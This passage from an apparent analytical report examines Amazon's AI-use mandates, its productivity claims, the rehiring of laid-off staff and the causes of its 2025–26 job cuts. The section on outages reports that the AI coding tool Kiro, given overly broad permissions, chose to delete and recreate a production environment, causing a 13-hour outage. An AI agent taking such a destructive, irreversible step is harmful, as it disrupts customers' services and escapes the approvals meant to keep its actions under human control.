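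The memo's wording also favors adoption. Engineers have to explain why AI does not help them "yet", and those who hold back are described as falling behind. Tilo points out that the memo does not say whether the figures enter formal performance reviews or promotion decisions. But it does link them to careers, which seems at odds with Amazon's earlier statements that AI use is not a performance metric. The timing is unlikely to have reassured employees, since Amazon made its cuts in Devices and Services the next day. Those cuts fell mainly on software developers, though there is no sign that AI use affected who lost their jobs.

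The two instructions are consistent, because a manager can ask why a team uses little AI and accept the answer. But the incentives conflict. An engineer who reports that AI does not help takes a personal risk, while the company gets most of the benefit, and the memo offers no specific protection. Amazon could reduce the doubt by publishing how many of these reports lead to changes, as it did for its Bureaucracy Mailbox.

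Caitlin Collins of Betterworks argues in Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) that an employer should first decide which business results it wants, then identify the behavior that leads to them. Betterworks sells performance management software, so she has an interest in employers taking this approach. Still, following her steps in that order would have exposed Kirorank's weakness early, since nobody could have named a business result that depends on using more tokens.

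### Employees outside engineering

The known targets apply to developers and engineering teams, but other office staff also report pressure to use AI. In March 2026 the Guardian interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, including software engineers, a user experience researcher and a data analyst. They said Amazon was pressing staff to use AI in all aspects of their work, according to beSpacific's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, an excerpt from the Guardian article. They said the rollout was haphazard and was hurting productivity. Some worried that they were training their own replacements.

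Amazon replied that its hundreds of thousands of corporate employees use AI in different ways, and that the vast majority of its teams report getting a lot of value from the tools. A handful of interviews can't refute a claim about most teams, but employees who fear for their jobs may not tell the company what they really think of its tools.

Written documents have long been central to how Amazon makes decisions, and some employees now write them with AI. One employee told the newsletter Big Technology that they would "end up in Focus", Amazon's performance management tool, for failing to keep up if their teammates used AI for documents and they did not. Colleagues' output therefore puts pressure on employees to use AI even without an official target. A product manager said that AI-written documents are easy to spot from their buzzwords, and that a document is now "basically just a box to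 check". If this is common, some of the extra writing resembles the pointless tasks on Kirorank, but it also takes up the time of colleagues who have to read it.

Amazon teams usually plan a new product by writing an imaginary press release and a list of questions and answers, which they refine before building anything. Some AWS teams now build a working demonstration first. Swami Sivasubramanian, who leads AWS's work on AI agents, realized that AI coding tools had made this easier for his teams than writing the document, GeekWire reported. The change affects people who plan products, even if they write no code.

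Executives have also promoted AI by example. Galetti, the head of human resources, began her career as a software developer and has described how AI got her writing software again. PPC Land's headline put her output at 100,000 lines of code. Amazon's engineering leaders warned against this kind of count in October.

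## Has AI made Amazon's employees more productive?

Some of Amazon's software teams probably produce much more with AI than before, but the company has published no productivity figure for its office staff as a whole. Its most impressive examples come from expert engineers or teams with few other duties. Amazon accepts that engineers were using AI tools in at least two incidents that disrupted its services. Research on programmers elsewhere finds that AI increases the amount of code they write far more than the amount of software they release.

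### Six engineers and 76 days

Amazon's executives often cite a project at Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. Six engineers using Kiro took 76 days to rebuild the software that runs the models. Jassy wrote in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that this might normally take 40 people about a year. Garman had estimated that it would take 30 developers 18 months, according to ThreatCluster's *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*. Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026) gives 30 developers and 12 to 18 months.

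Six people working for 76 days amounts to about 15 person-months, compared with 360 to 540 in these estimates. That would make the team 24 to 36 times as productive. But the baseline is a guess, because nobody built the new engine the old way. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, said the original estimate also covered moving customers and models to the new system, which apparently was not part of the 76 days.

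Amazon also claims a twentyfold productivity gain per developer, based on a rise from 2 to 40 commits (saved changes to a program's code) per week. Commits vary greatly in size, so twenty times as many do not necessarily represent twenty times as much useful work.

The team was far from typical. It included some of Amazon's leading experts in the field and two of its "distinguished engineers", a very senior rank. They also built the engine from scratch, so they did not have to work around old code.

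### Prime Video and the Stores pilot

Six engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's video streaming service, tried a similar approach for ten days. They made 556 commits, compared with a baseline of 96, and the estimated time to finish their project fell from 90 weeks to 24. But a senior engineer had spent three weeks beforehand dividing the work into small, detailed tasks, and the six had no other projects, few meetings and no on-call duties.

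Amazon attributes the gain to three factors of 1.5 each: faster routine work, uninterrupted concentration and instant access to expert knowledge through AI agents. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 3.4 times, well below the nearly sixfold rise in commits. Uninterrupted concentration also doesn't require AI, and the other two factors alone would give a gain of only 2.25 times.

A pilot in Stores is better evidence, because it followed about 50 ordinary teams with existing code and normal duties for most of a year. It compared the rate at which each team put features into use with that team's earlier rate. According to Liguori, half the teams reached less than three times their earlier rate, while the other half had a median of 4.5 times, with some above ten times.

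Amazon's marketing leaves out the weaker half of the teams. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* gives 4.5 as the median for "typical engineers", and HumanX's *Redefining Software Development* (2026), the program for a conference session, also presents it as the overall result. If Liguori is right, the median for all the teams was lower, perhaps around three, which would still be a very large gain.

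Amazon attributes the results of the better-performing half of the pilot's teams to their new ways of working. But the pilot does not isolate the effect of those changes, and Amazon has not published the data needed to check whether those teams were stronger from the start.

| Example | Result with AI | Baseline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock engine | 6 people, 76 days | Estimate of 30 to 40 people for 12 to 18 months | Leading experts, new code |
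| Prime Video sprint | 556 commits in 10 days | 96 commits | No other duties, tasks prepared in advance |
| Stores pilot, better half | Median of 4.5 times as many features | Each team's own past | Ordinary teams, but only the better half |
| Kiro notification feature | A day and a half | Estimate of four weeks | One engineer, one feature |
| Grocery design documents | A few hours | Five days | One team that Amazon chose to publicize |

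The Kiro example comes from GeekWire and the grocery example from Amazon's own post. According to Constellation Research, Amazon has also said that its Transform product saved 700,000 hours of work, but that figure is for moving software to AWS and does not measure the productivity of Amazon's staff.

Estimates of time saved need particular caution. In a trial by the research organization METR, described by Quartz (2026), developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered that evidence unreliable.

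### Outages and AI-assisted changes

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked two AWS disruptions to Amazon's AI coding tools. In one of them, in December 2025, engineers let the AI tool Kiro change a system, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

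In a published rebuttal, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region, GeekWire reported, but blamed a user who had set up access controls incorrectly. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Amazon said Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said the engineers in both incidents had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said the second incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use. AWS has since introduced mandatory reviews and training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*.

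The two accounts of the December incident mostly agree on the facts, including that Kiro was in use and that the engineer's permissions were too broad, but they disagree about what to call the cause. An engineer working without AI could have made the same mistake with those permissions, but companies that give AI agents an employee's access need controls designed for agents.

Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in a single week in March 2026. In the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices or their account details for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the reference to AI was later deleted.

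Amazon acknowledged that one of the incidents involved AI tools. It said the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate advice, not faulty code written by AI, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

It is unclear how far Amazon tightened its rules afterwards. Treadwell, who oversees the shop's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon later denied that every such change needed this approval, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

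Amazon has not published the number of failures per change before and after its engineers adopted AI tools, so these incidents do not establish that AI made its software less reliable. Even if the failure rate per change stayed the same, a team that released three times as many changes would have about three times as many failures. Preventing the additional failures takes more testing and review, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

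### Two studies of programmers elsewhere

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

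To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when developers started using the tools and grew as they kept using them. Two alternative methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

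Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study can't fully separate AI's effect from their motivation. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Amazon has been writing software since the 1990s, so it may find it harder to repeat the gains of its newest projects across the company.

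The number of pull requests across the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and reviewers could not keep up. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss slower problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

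Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many current developers use AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives their estimates for developers using autocomplete and both kinds of AI agent they studied, those that work alongside a developer and those that work alone.

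| Stage of production | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage, which the researchers attribute to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found more new apps in major app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

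The study covers only public code, so it leaves out the internal software that companies such as Amazon write. A count of releases can also miss improvements if each release contains more. Quartz points out that some of the code may ship later, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

Amazon described the same gap in its June 2026 post on frontier teams, writing that commits were surging but that features reaching customers had "not kept the same pace". Liguori described work that once took 9 to 12 months and now takes one or two. If managers still spend two months deciding whether to build a product and two more approving its launch, the total time falls from 13–16 months to 5–6. The whole process is then less than three times as fast, even though building is six to nine times as fast.

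### From time saved to jobs saved

Sivasubramanian of AWS has said that developers typically spend 20% to 30% of their time writing code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer workflow poised for change as AWS advances continuous-learning AI agents* (2025). If coding takes 25% of their time and AI reduces that to nothing, they can produce at most a third more, because the rest of their work still takes as long as before.

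Suppose ten engineers each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total, and AI makes their coding five times as fast but raises their review time by 50% because they have to check its work. The last column assumes that AI also halves the time they spend on everything else, including meetings, planning and fixing faults.

| Weekly hours for the same output | Before AI | Faster coding | Other work halved too |
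|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Everything else | 260 | 260 | 130 |
| **Total** | **400** | **340** | **210** |
| **Engineers needed** | **10** | **8.5** | **5.25** |

Making coding five times as fast saves the work of only 1.5 engineers. The much larger saving in the last column comes mostly from work other than coding, so the agents AWS is trying to build for operations and security could affect jobs more than better coding tools would.

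Cochran helped Amazon teams adopt AI. In *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows* (2026), he said that a day's wait for code review hardly matters when a change takes five days to write, but is a serious delay when writing it takes an hour. The most productive teams therefore changed how they reviewed code as well as how they wrote it.

Saving hours also doesn't automatically make a job unnecessary. In the faster coding example, each engineer gains six hours a week, but the company can cut a job only if it reorganizes the work so that fewer people cover all of it. Someone still has to be on call at night, and a small team may already have the minimum number of people for that.

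The effect on jobs then depends on how much more software the company wants. If the employer of the ten engineers wants 18% more, it still needs all ten. If it wants 30% more, it needs about eleven. Amazon could use the time saved to clear a backlog of projects, or keep its output the same and employ fewer people.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level and pull requests per developer grew to 2.09 times, so about 50% more people must have been submitting code. The additional people may have included new hires and managers who had returned to programming.

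Amazon has published no comparable measurements for recruiters, marketers and other office staff. The results for software teams don't show whether AI saves these employees more time or less time than it saves engineers.

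## Why is Amazon contacting people it laid off?

Amazon is probably writing to former employees because it has vacancies, especially in AI and cloud computing, that they could fill quickly. Many American employers rehire former staff, and AWS discussed doing so after the 2022–23 cuts. The outreach is weak evidence that Amazon regrets its recent cuts, because the company has not published how many people returned or whether they got their old jobs back.

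### The recruiters' emails

In August 2026, recruiters for Amazon's AI agents group wrote to former employees about jobs in AI and machine learning, according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026). Business Insider reported the outreach in September, after seeing some of the emails. Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS oversees the group, and one recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". (A boomerang hire is someone who returns to a former employer.) In one email, a recruiter promised "some really compelling work happening across AI/ML right now".

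A recruiter for AWS finance approached another former employee, who had left on good terms. IT之家's *内部邮件曝光* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, reports that this person would need only one fairly short round of interviews before the offer stage. The recruiter also asked whether the office attendance rule had been the main reason for leaving, so that Amazon could consider the person's preferences about remote work and location in future.

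The question about attendance makes most sense if the person had resigned. Both articles report that Amazon contacted some people it had laid off, but neither specifies how many of these particular emails it sent or whether the recipients had lost their jobs or left by choice. The outreach attracted attention because it followed more than 30,000 job cuts, but some recipients may have left before the cuts began.

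### Amazon's reply and the precedent of 2023

Amazon spokesperson Haley Silva said rehiring was a normal, long-standing practice across the company. Former employees could be considered for vacancies even if Amazon had laid them off. She denied that the outreach was aimed specifically at people who had left over the attendance rule, which she said had not changed. Amazon also denied that this was a new hiring strategy for AI (Ramesh, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help*).

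The emails fit most of this reply. The finance recruiter was not filling an AI job, which supports Amazon's point that the practice extends beyond AI jobs. Silva also said that rehiring and interview practices were consistent across the company, which could be true if other returning employees get short interviews too. But a recruiter who asks about remote work has little to offer someone who left over the attendance rule, unless Amazon makes an exception or changes the rule.

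AWS had considered a similar approach in 2023. At a staff meeting that year, an employee asked Ian Wilson, a human resources vice president at AWS, about rehiring recently laid-off workers. He replied that many of them were eligible and asked how AWS could "proactively extend an invitation" to those who were ready to return, according to leaked audio quoted in Gizmodo's *Leaked Audio Suggests Amazon Is Considering Giving Laid Off Workers Their Jobs Back*. Amazon had frozen hiring at the time, so he could offer them little. A spokesperson told Insider (now Business Insider) that the quotes lacked context.

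In his quoted remarks, Wilson praised the experience people had gained at Amazon but did not describe the layoffs as a mistake, though Gizmodo suggested that Amazon might regret them. His remarks support Silva's claim that the idea is not new.

Amazon laid off one employee in January 2023 and rehired her to the same social marketing team four months later, according to People Matters' *Amazon's layoff*. She took a newly opened job that covered a different line of business.

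### How common rehiring is

*Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* (Richardson, 2025), by the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, defines boomerang hires as people who were once active on an employer's payroll, went inactive and then returned. In ADP's US data, they made up 35% of new hires in March 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The average since 2018 was also 31%.

These percentages are shares of new hires, who are a small group. ADP's *Job growth is sluggish, but new hires are on the upswing* (2025) defines new hires as workers who joined a payroll in the last three months, and puts them at 4.4% of all employees in October 2025. If 35% of them were returning workers, those returning would make up about 1.5% of all employees.

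ADP's definition also covers much more than reversed layoffs, including people who resigned and came back and possibly seasonal workers who return every year. The share depends on the job market too. It fell to 26% in March 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting and employers were competing for each other's staff.

In the information sector, nearly two-thirds of new hires in March 2025 were returning employees, about twice the share a year earlier. IT之家 applies this figure to the technology industry, but the information sector in official statistics also includes film, broadcasting and publishing, where employers may rehire people for new projects. The sector's average over the previous 12 months was 45%, which is a better guide than one month's figure.

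A more relevant figure for Amazon comes from Visier, which sells workforce analysis software. It studied 2.4 million employees at 142 companies worldwide and found that employers later rehired about 5.3% of the people they laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but recently rose. *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* adds that Visier used data from 2018 to 2024 and counted people who returned within 15 months.

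The ADP and Visier figures are compatible because they measure shares of different groups. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people, then later rehires 53 of them and hires 98 newcomers. About 35% of its new hires are returning employees, although only 5.3% of the people it laid off have returned.

At Visier's rate, Amazon would rehire about 1,600 of the 30,000 people in its two big layoff rounds. That would be ordinary for a large employer, even if each return looked like a reversal to the team involved. It is too early to compare Amazon with this average. Most of the Americans notified in January 2026 stayed on the payroll until late April, so their 15 months will not end until the summer of 2027.

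Other technology companies have also recruited former staff. Salesforce encouraged people to return in 2023, months after cutting about 8,000 jobs, Ramesh notes. Former employees made up one in five of the software engineers Google hired for AI work in 2025, a higher share than in earlier years, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*.

### Amazon's other office hiring in 2026

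Amazon kept recruiting for office jobs throughout the year. In CRN's *AWS CEO Says AI Not 'Taking Away Jobs'*, the company confirmed that more than 11,000 interns and early-career software engineers would join it worldwide in 2026. Garman, the head of AWS, cited the number as evidence that AI was not eliminating jobs.

The 11,000 can't be compared directly with the 16,000 jobs cut in January, because interns usually stay for only a few months and Amazon did not say how many of the 11,000 would have permanent jobs. Shimkus also says in *Pushing back on AI job loss fears* that the number was in line with recent years, so Amazon was continuing its usual program rather than expanding it.

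Garman also said that Amazon employed more software developers in June 2026 than two years earlier (Fore, 2026, *'Wipe out and change are different'*). Software engineers were the largest group laid off in Washington state in both big rounds. If Garman is right, Amazon must have hired more developers over those two years than it lost, perhaps in other places or at other levels of seniority. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new developers were recent graduates.

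Pay could be part of the reason for hiring entry-level staff. Garman called them "your cheapest employees", and said they were willing to learn new tools and had no bad habits. He also said Amazon was starting to look more for the ability to learn than for existing skills. Inviting former AI specialists back is different, since their main appeal is experience.

Amazon also had vacancies outside software. In June 2026, AWS marketing had about 160 open jobs and was losing staff to other employers, according to Particle.news' *AWS Marketing Chief Urges Staff to Recruit Laid-Off Meta Employees*. AWS's chief marketing officer, Julia White, asked employees to contact people Meta had recently laid off. She said pay was one factor in the departures but not the main one. A company can therefore be short of staff in one department while it cuts jobs in others, and may try to recruit a competitor's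 former staff as well as its own.

### Did the cuts go too far?

A company that cuts too many jobs may have to ask people back to get the work done. The best evidence of this comes from other employers. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna resumed hiring human customer service staff after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected.

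One reason for such reversals is that managers may not know everything a job involves. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employees do a lot of work outside their job descriptions, such as holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team. A company may notice this work only after the person who did it has left.

A survey by the staffing company Robert Half suggests that reversals are fairly common. About 29% of employers, and 32% of those in technology, had refilled jobs they had eliminated, according to TechSpot. Ramesh describes the figure more narrowly, as the share of US hiring managers who had cut jobs after introducing AI and then had to hire for the same or similar roles. The new employees were not necessarily the people who had been laid off. Robert Half earns money by finding staff, so it benefits if employers believe that cutting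 jobs was a mistake.

None of these sources documents a case at Amazon. The known emails don't offer anyone a job that Amazon eliminated, and the company kept cutting jobs in October and December, after the outreach began. Amazon may have cut too many people from particular teams, but that would be hard to see from outside. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies often keep quiet about such reversals.

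### Did Amazon need different skills?

The emails from Sivasubramanian's group fit this explanation better. They went to people who had worked in AI and machine learning, at a time when Amazon was competing with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for such staff. Amazon has records of how its former employees performed, and they already know its systems and ways of working, so they should be quicker to assess and train than other candidates.

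But a change in the skills Amazon needed doesn't fully explain why it would contact people it had recently laid off. It cut jobs in its AGI group in both January and July, so some of the people it laid off probably had the experience that the AI agents group wanted. Most employees in the United States also had 90 days to look for another job inside the company. If Amazon later invited the same specialists back, either the right jobs opened too late or the internal search failed to match them with those jobs.

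The outreach could also be both routine and a response to a shortage of AI specialists. Amazon may always have allowed rehiring, as Silva said, while one group used the practice more actively because it was short of staff. This explanation fits the known emails and the 2023 precedent better than the idea that Amazon is undoing its cuts. The recruiter's use of the word "initiative" suggests an organized effort, but it may have been just the name of a mailing list.

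### What data would settle the question

Amazon could largely settle the question by publishing how many of the people it laid off have returned, to which jobs and at what pay. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | The cuts went too far | Amazon needed different skills | Routine recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of laid-off people rehired | Well above Visier's 5.3% | Higher among AI specialists | Close to 5.3% |
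| Jobs they return to | The same work, often on the same team | Mostly AI and cloud computing | Spread across the company |
| Pay | Similar to before, or higher | Higher for scarce skills | Similar to other new hires |
| Outreach compared with earlier years | A rise in the teams that lost staff | A rise in AI groups | Little change |

Job titles alone would not show whether a rehire reversed a layoff. The marketing employee who returned in 2023 rejoined her old team but did different work, so her return could count as a reversal or as filling an ordinary vacancy. The data would also have to separate people who were laid off from those who resigned, which ADP's definition does not do.

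Pay matters because a company can rehire people on worse terms. In 2023, outside recruiters offered people laid off by Amazon contract work at the company, and one of them refused to return for half the money, according to The Spokesman-Review. If Amazon rehired many people that way, it would still need their work but would be giving them lower pay and less job security. The emails reported in September do not appear to have mentioned pay.

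Few former employees might return even if Amazon needed them, because they can refuse. Beaumont said that many don't want to go back to a company that laid them off, and that those who consider it ask for more money and want to know how AI will affect their chances of promotion. To show how much it needed its former staff, Amazon would have to publish how many people it invited and how many declined, as well as how many returned.

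## What explains the cuts?

Amazon probably cut these jobs for several reasons. Its own explanation, that it had hired too fast and built up too many layers of management, accounts for part of the two big rounds. Most of the smaller rounds seem to come from changes to particular businesses. AI had probably not taken over the work of most people who left, though Amazon expected to need fewer office staff as it used AI more. The cuts also save money, but very little compared with what the company spends on data centers.

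A single reorganization can combine all of these causes. Suppose Amazon merges two teams of engineers. It no longer needs one of the two managers, it cancels a product that three engineers worked on, and it expects AI tools to cover the work of two more. Six people lose their jobs for three reasons, and the money saved helps pay for the company's other spending, including chips.

### Amazon's stated reasons

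Amazon has described AI's role in different ways since June 2025, when Jassy forecast in his memo that AI would reduce the office workforce.

| Date | Speaker | Main reason for the cuts | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jassy | No cuts announced | Expected to reduce office staff over the next few years |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Fewer layers, more ownership | Speeds up innovation, so Amazon must be leaner |
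| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | Culture | Not the cause "right now" |
| January 2026 | Galetti | Layers, ownership, bureaucracy | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Company statement | Layers, ownership, bureaucracy | Not the cause of most cuts |
| July 2026 | Spokesperson, on the AGI group | Sharper focus | A field in which Amazon keeps investing |
| October and December 2026 | Spokespeople | Team structure and priorities | Not mentioned in the quoted remarks |

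Galetti came closest to giving AI as a reason in October 2025, when she called it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" (quoted in Axios, *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes*, 2025). But her argument was about keeping up with competitors and did not depend on AI having automated any jobs.

Spokesperson Kelly Nantel then said that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", without giving specifics. The remark appears in techyes.pages.dev's *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, apparently a copy of a news article. Amazon used almost the same words about the January round in a statement printed by Carrier Management (2026). If "the vast majority" means 90%, for example, AI could still have been a reason for 3,000 of the 30,000 cuts in the two big rounds.

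Jassy gave his explanation when asked about headcount on an earnings call, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He argued that rapid growth can weaken the sense of ownership among the people who do the actual work, Fortune (2025) reported.

There is only weak evidence that Amazon issued a new denial in December 2026 that AI was behind the cuts. Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, wrote that Amazon was making a point of ruling out AI, but the article quotes nobody from the company doing so. Glasser's quoted remarks are about team structures and do not mention AI. EconoTimes wrote more cautiously that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts. Grace L. also wrote that Amazon had described the December cuts as part of an earlier round, but KIRO 7 linked that remark to the Washington notice filed in November.

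Jassy's forecast and the later denials can all be true, because he was writing about the next few years and the denials concerned particular rounds of cuts. But in the 18 months since the memo, Amazon has not announced that the reduction he expected has begun or explained how outsiders would recognize it.

### Has AI already replaced people?

After the January round, many people assumed Amazon was carrying out the plan in Jassy's memo, according to News Arena India. An AI-related layoff can happen in two ways. A tool may already do the work, so the team produces as much as before when somebody leaves. Or managers may cut the job because they expect the remaining staff to cope with the help of AI. Colleagues then have to absorb the work until the tools are good enough, and the company may need to hire again if the tools never get that good.

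If AI had already replaced many people, the cuts should have fallen mainly on work AI does well, and Amazon should have needed fewer people for that work afterwards. Software engineers, who have some of the most capable AI tools, were the largest group cut in Washington state in both big rounds. But engineers probably make up a large share of Amazon's office staff there, and Garman said the company employed more developers in June 2026 than two years earlier. Amazon's most impressive productivity figures also come from selected teams, and faster coding alone eliminates few jobs.

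There is better evidence that managers were counting on AI to help after the cuts. Nickelsburg found little sign in January that AI was replacing jobs outright, but some employees said that Amazon increasingly asked them to use AI tools to make up for colleagues who had already left. Other employees told CNBC that their workloads had risen, as one would expect if AI had so far taken on only part of that work.

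N. Lee Plumb, who lost his job in the January round after eight years at Amazon, doubts that AI explains the layoffs. He was his team's head of "AI enablement" and said the company had flagged him as one of the top users of its AI coding tool. His case is good evidence that heavy AI use did not protect everyone, but it does not show why Amazon cut his job. Carrier Management noted that Plumb was also running for Congress on a promise to stop technology companies from using work visas to replace Americans. He therefore had a political reason to favor an explanation other than AI.

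### Do the cuts pay for data centers?

Nickelsburg also reported that experts saw repeated layoffs at Amazon and other large technology companies as a way to free up capital for data centers. Microsoft has said rising AI investment is one reason for its job cuts, according to Grace L., but Amazon rejects that explanation. Jassy said in October 2025 that Amazon's cuts were not really driven by finances.

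Amazon's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, has grown very quickly. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year. Jassy raised the plan to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October, the Associated Press reported (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The 2026 figure also includes robots and satellites, but the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that most of the money was for AWS.

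This has left the company highly profitable but short of free cash, the money its operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon reported a record operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026. Over the 12 months to the end of September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but it spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting proceeds from property and equipment sales and incentives. That left an outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier.

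Profit and cash can diverge this far because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years the company uses it, while the company pays for it upfront. A company can cover such a gap by drawing on reserves, borrowing or selling investments. Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund the plan, according to Wallstreetcn, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

Customers have already promised part of the money Amazon hopes to earn from the new data centers. The AI company Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Investors were still uneasy, and the shares fell about 5% after the October results. Amazon therefore had a reason to show it was controlling costs elsewhere, even if it did not need the savings to pay for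 construction.

Amazon's known office cuts did not grow as its planned AI spending rose, which suggests that the layoffs were not mainly a way to fund AI. The January round does fit a funding motive, because Amazon made it shortly before announcing the $200 billion plan. But after Jassy added $20 billion in July, the known office cuts through early December came to fewer than 2,500 jobs. Amazon also cut AI staff in its AGI group in both January and July.

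### How much the cuts save

A rough calculation also counts against the idea that Amazon cut jobs mainly to fund capital spending. Amazon does not publish what an average office employee costs. If salary, shares, benefits and office space come to $300,000 a year, cutting 18,000 jobs would save $5.4 billion a year. That is about 2.5% of the $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, or about nine days' worth.

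The $300,000 is an assumption. The closest sourced figure is the average manager's salary, which Shibu puts at about $134,000. That salary leaves out shares and benefits, so it probably understates the full cost of employing a manager. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Yearly saving from 18,000 job cuts | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $134,000 (salary only) | $2.4 billion | 1.1% |
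| $300,000 | $5.4 billion | 2.5% |
| $500,000 | $9.0 billion | 4.1% |

Amazon saved less than that in 2026. Most of the Americans cut in January stayed on the payroll until late April, so the company saved at most about eight months of their pay. Eight months' pay for 16,000 people at $300,000 a year each would be $3.2 billion, before subtracting severance. The autumn cuts saved almost nothing before the end of the year.

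The percentages also compare a recurring saving with spending on equipment that lasts several years. Amazon avoids the $5.4 billion in running costs every year as long as it does not refill the jobs, while the $220 billion is one year's investment. If the equipment lasts ten years on average, it costs $22 billion a year. The saving is about a quarter of that, which makes the job cuts look much more important.

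But that calculation includes only one year of investment. If Amazon spent $220 billion every year, by the tenth year it would be paying $22 billion for each of ten years' equipment, or $220 billion in total. The saving would again be about 2.5% of the yearly cost. Since Amazon plans to spend even more in 2027, the lower percentage is the better guide to whether job cuts could fund a lasting expansion.

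Data centers also bring in income, unlike job cuts, which only reduce costs. AWS's operating income was $6.4 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is more than the assumed saving from the job cuts for a whole year.

A rise in supply costs can also easily cancel out the saving. Jassy told investors that higher memory chip prices were the main reason for adding $20 billion to the plan, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press report *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. That increase was nearly four times the assumed yearly saving.

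The cuts matter more to reported profit. At the same assumed cost, eliminating the 30,000 jobs in the two big rounds would save about $2.25 billion a quarter, or 1.1% of Amazon's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The operating margin that quarter was 13.9%, up from 9.7% a year earlier. Most of the difference came from two special charges in the 2025 quarter, for a legal settlement and severance. Without them, operating income that quarter would have been $21.7 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion*, and the margin about 12%.

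That leaves an improvement of about 1.9 percentage points, and the job cuts could account for a good part of it if Amazon did not replace the workers it cut. New hiring would reduce the effect, and the earlier date of Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, makes the two quarters harder to compare. Still, it is more plausible that Amazon wanted to protect profit than that it needed to fund data centers, and it could have wanted to protect profit without any AI boom.

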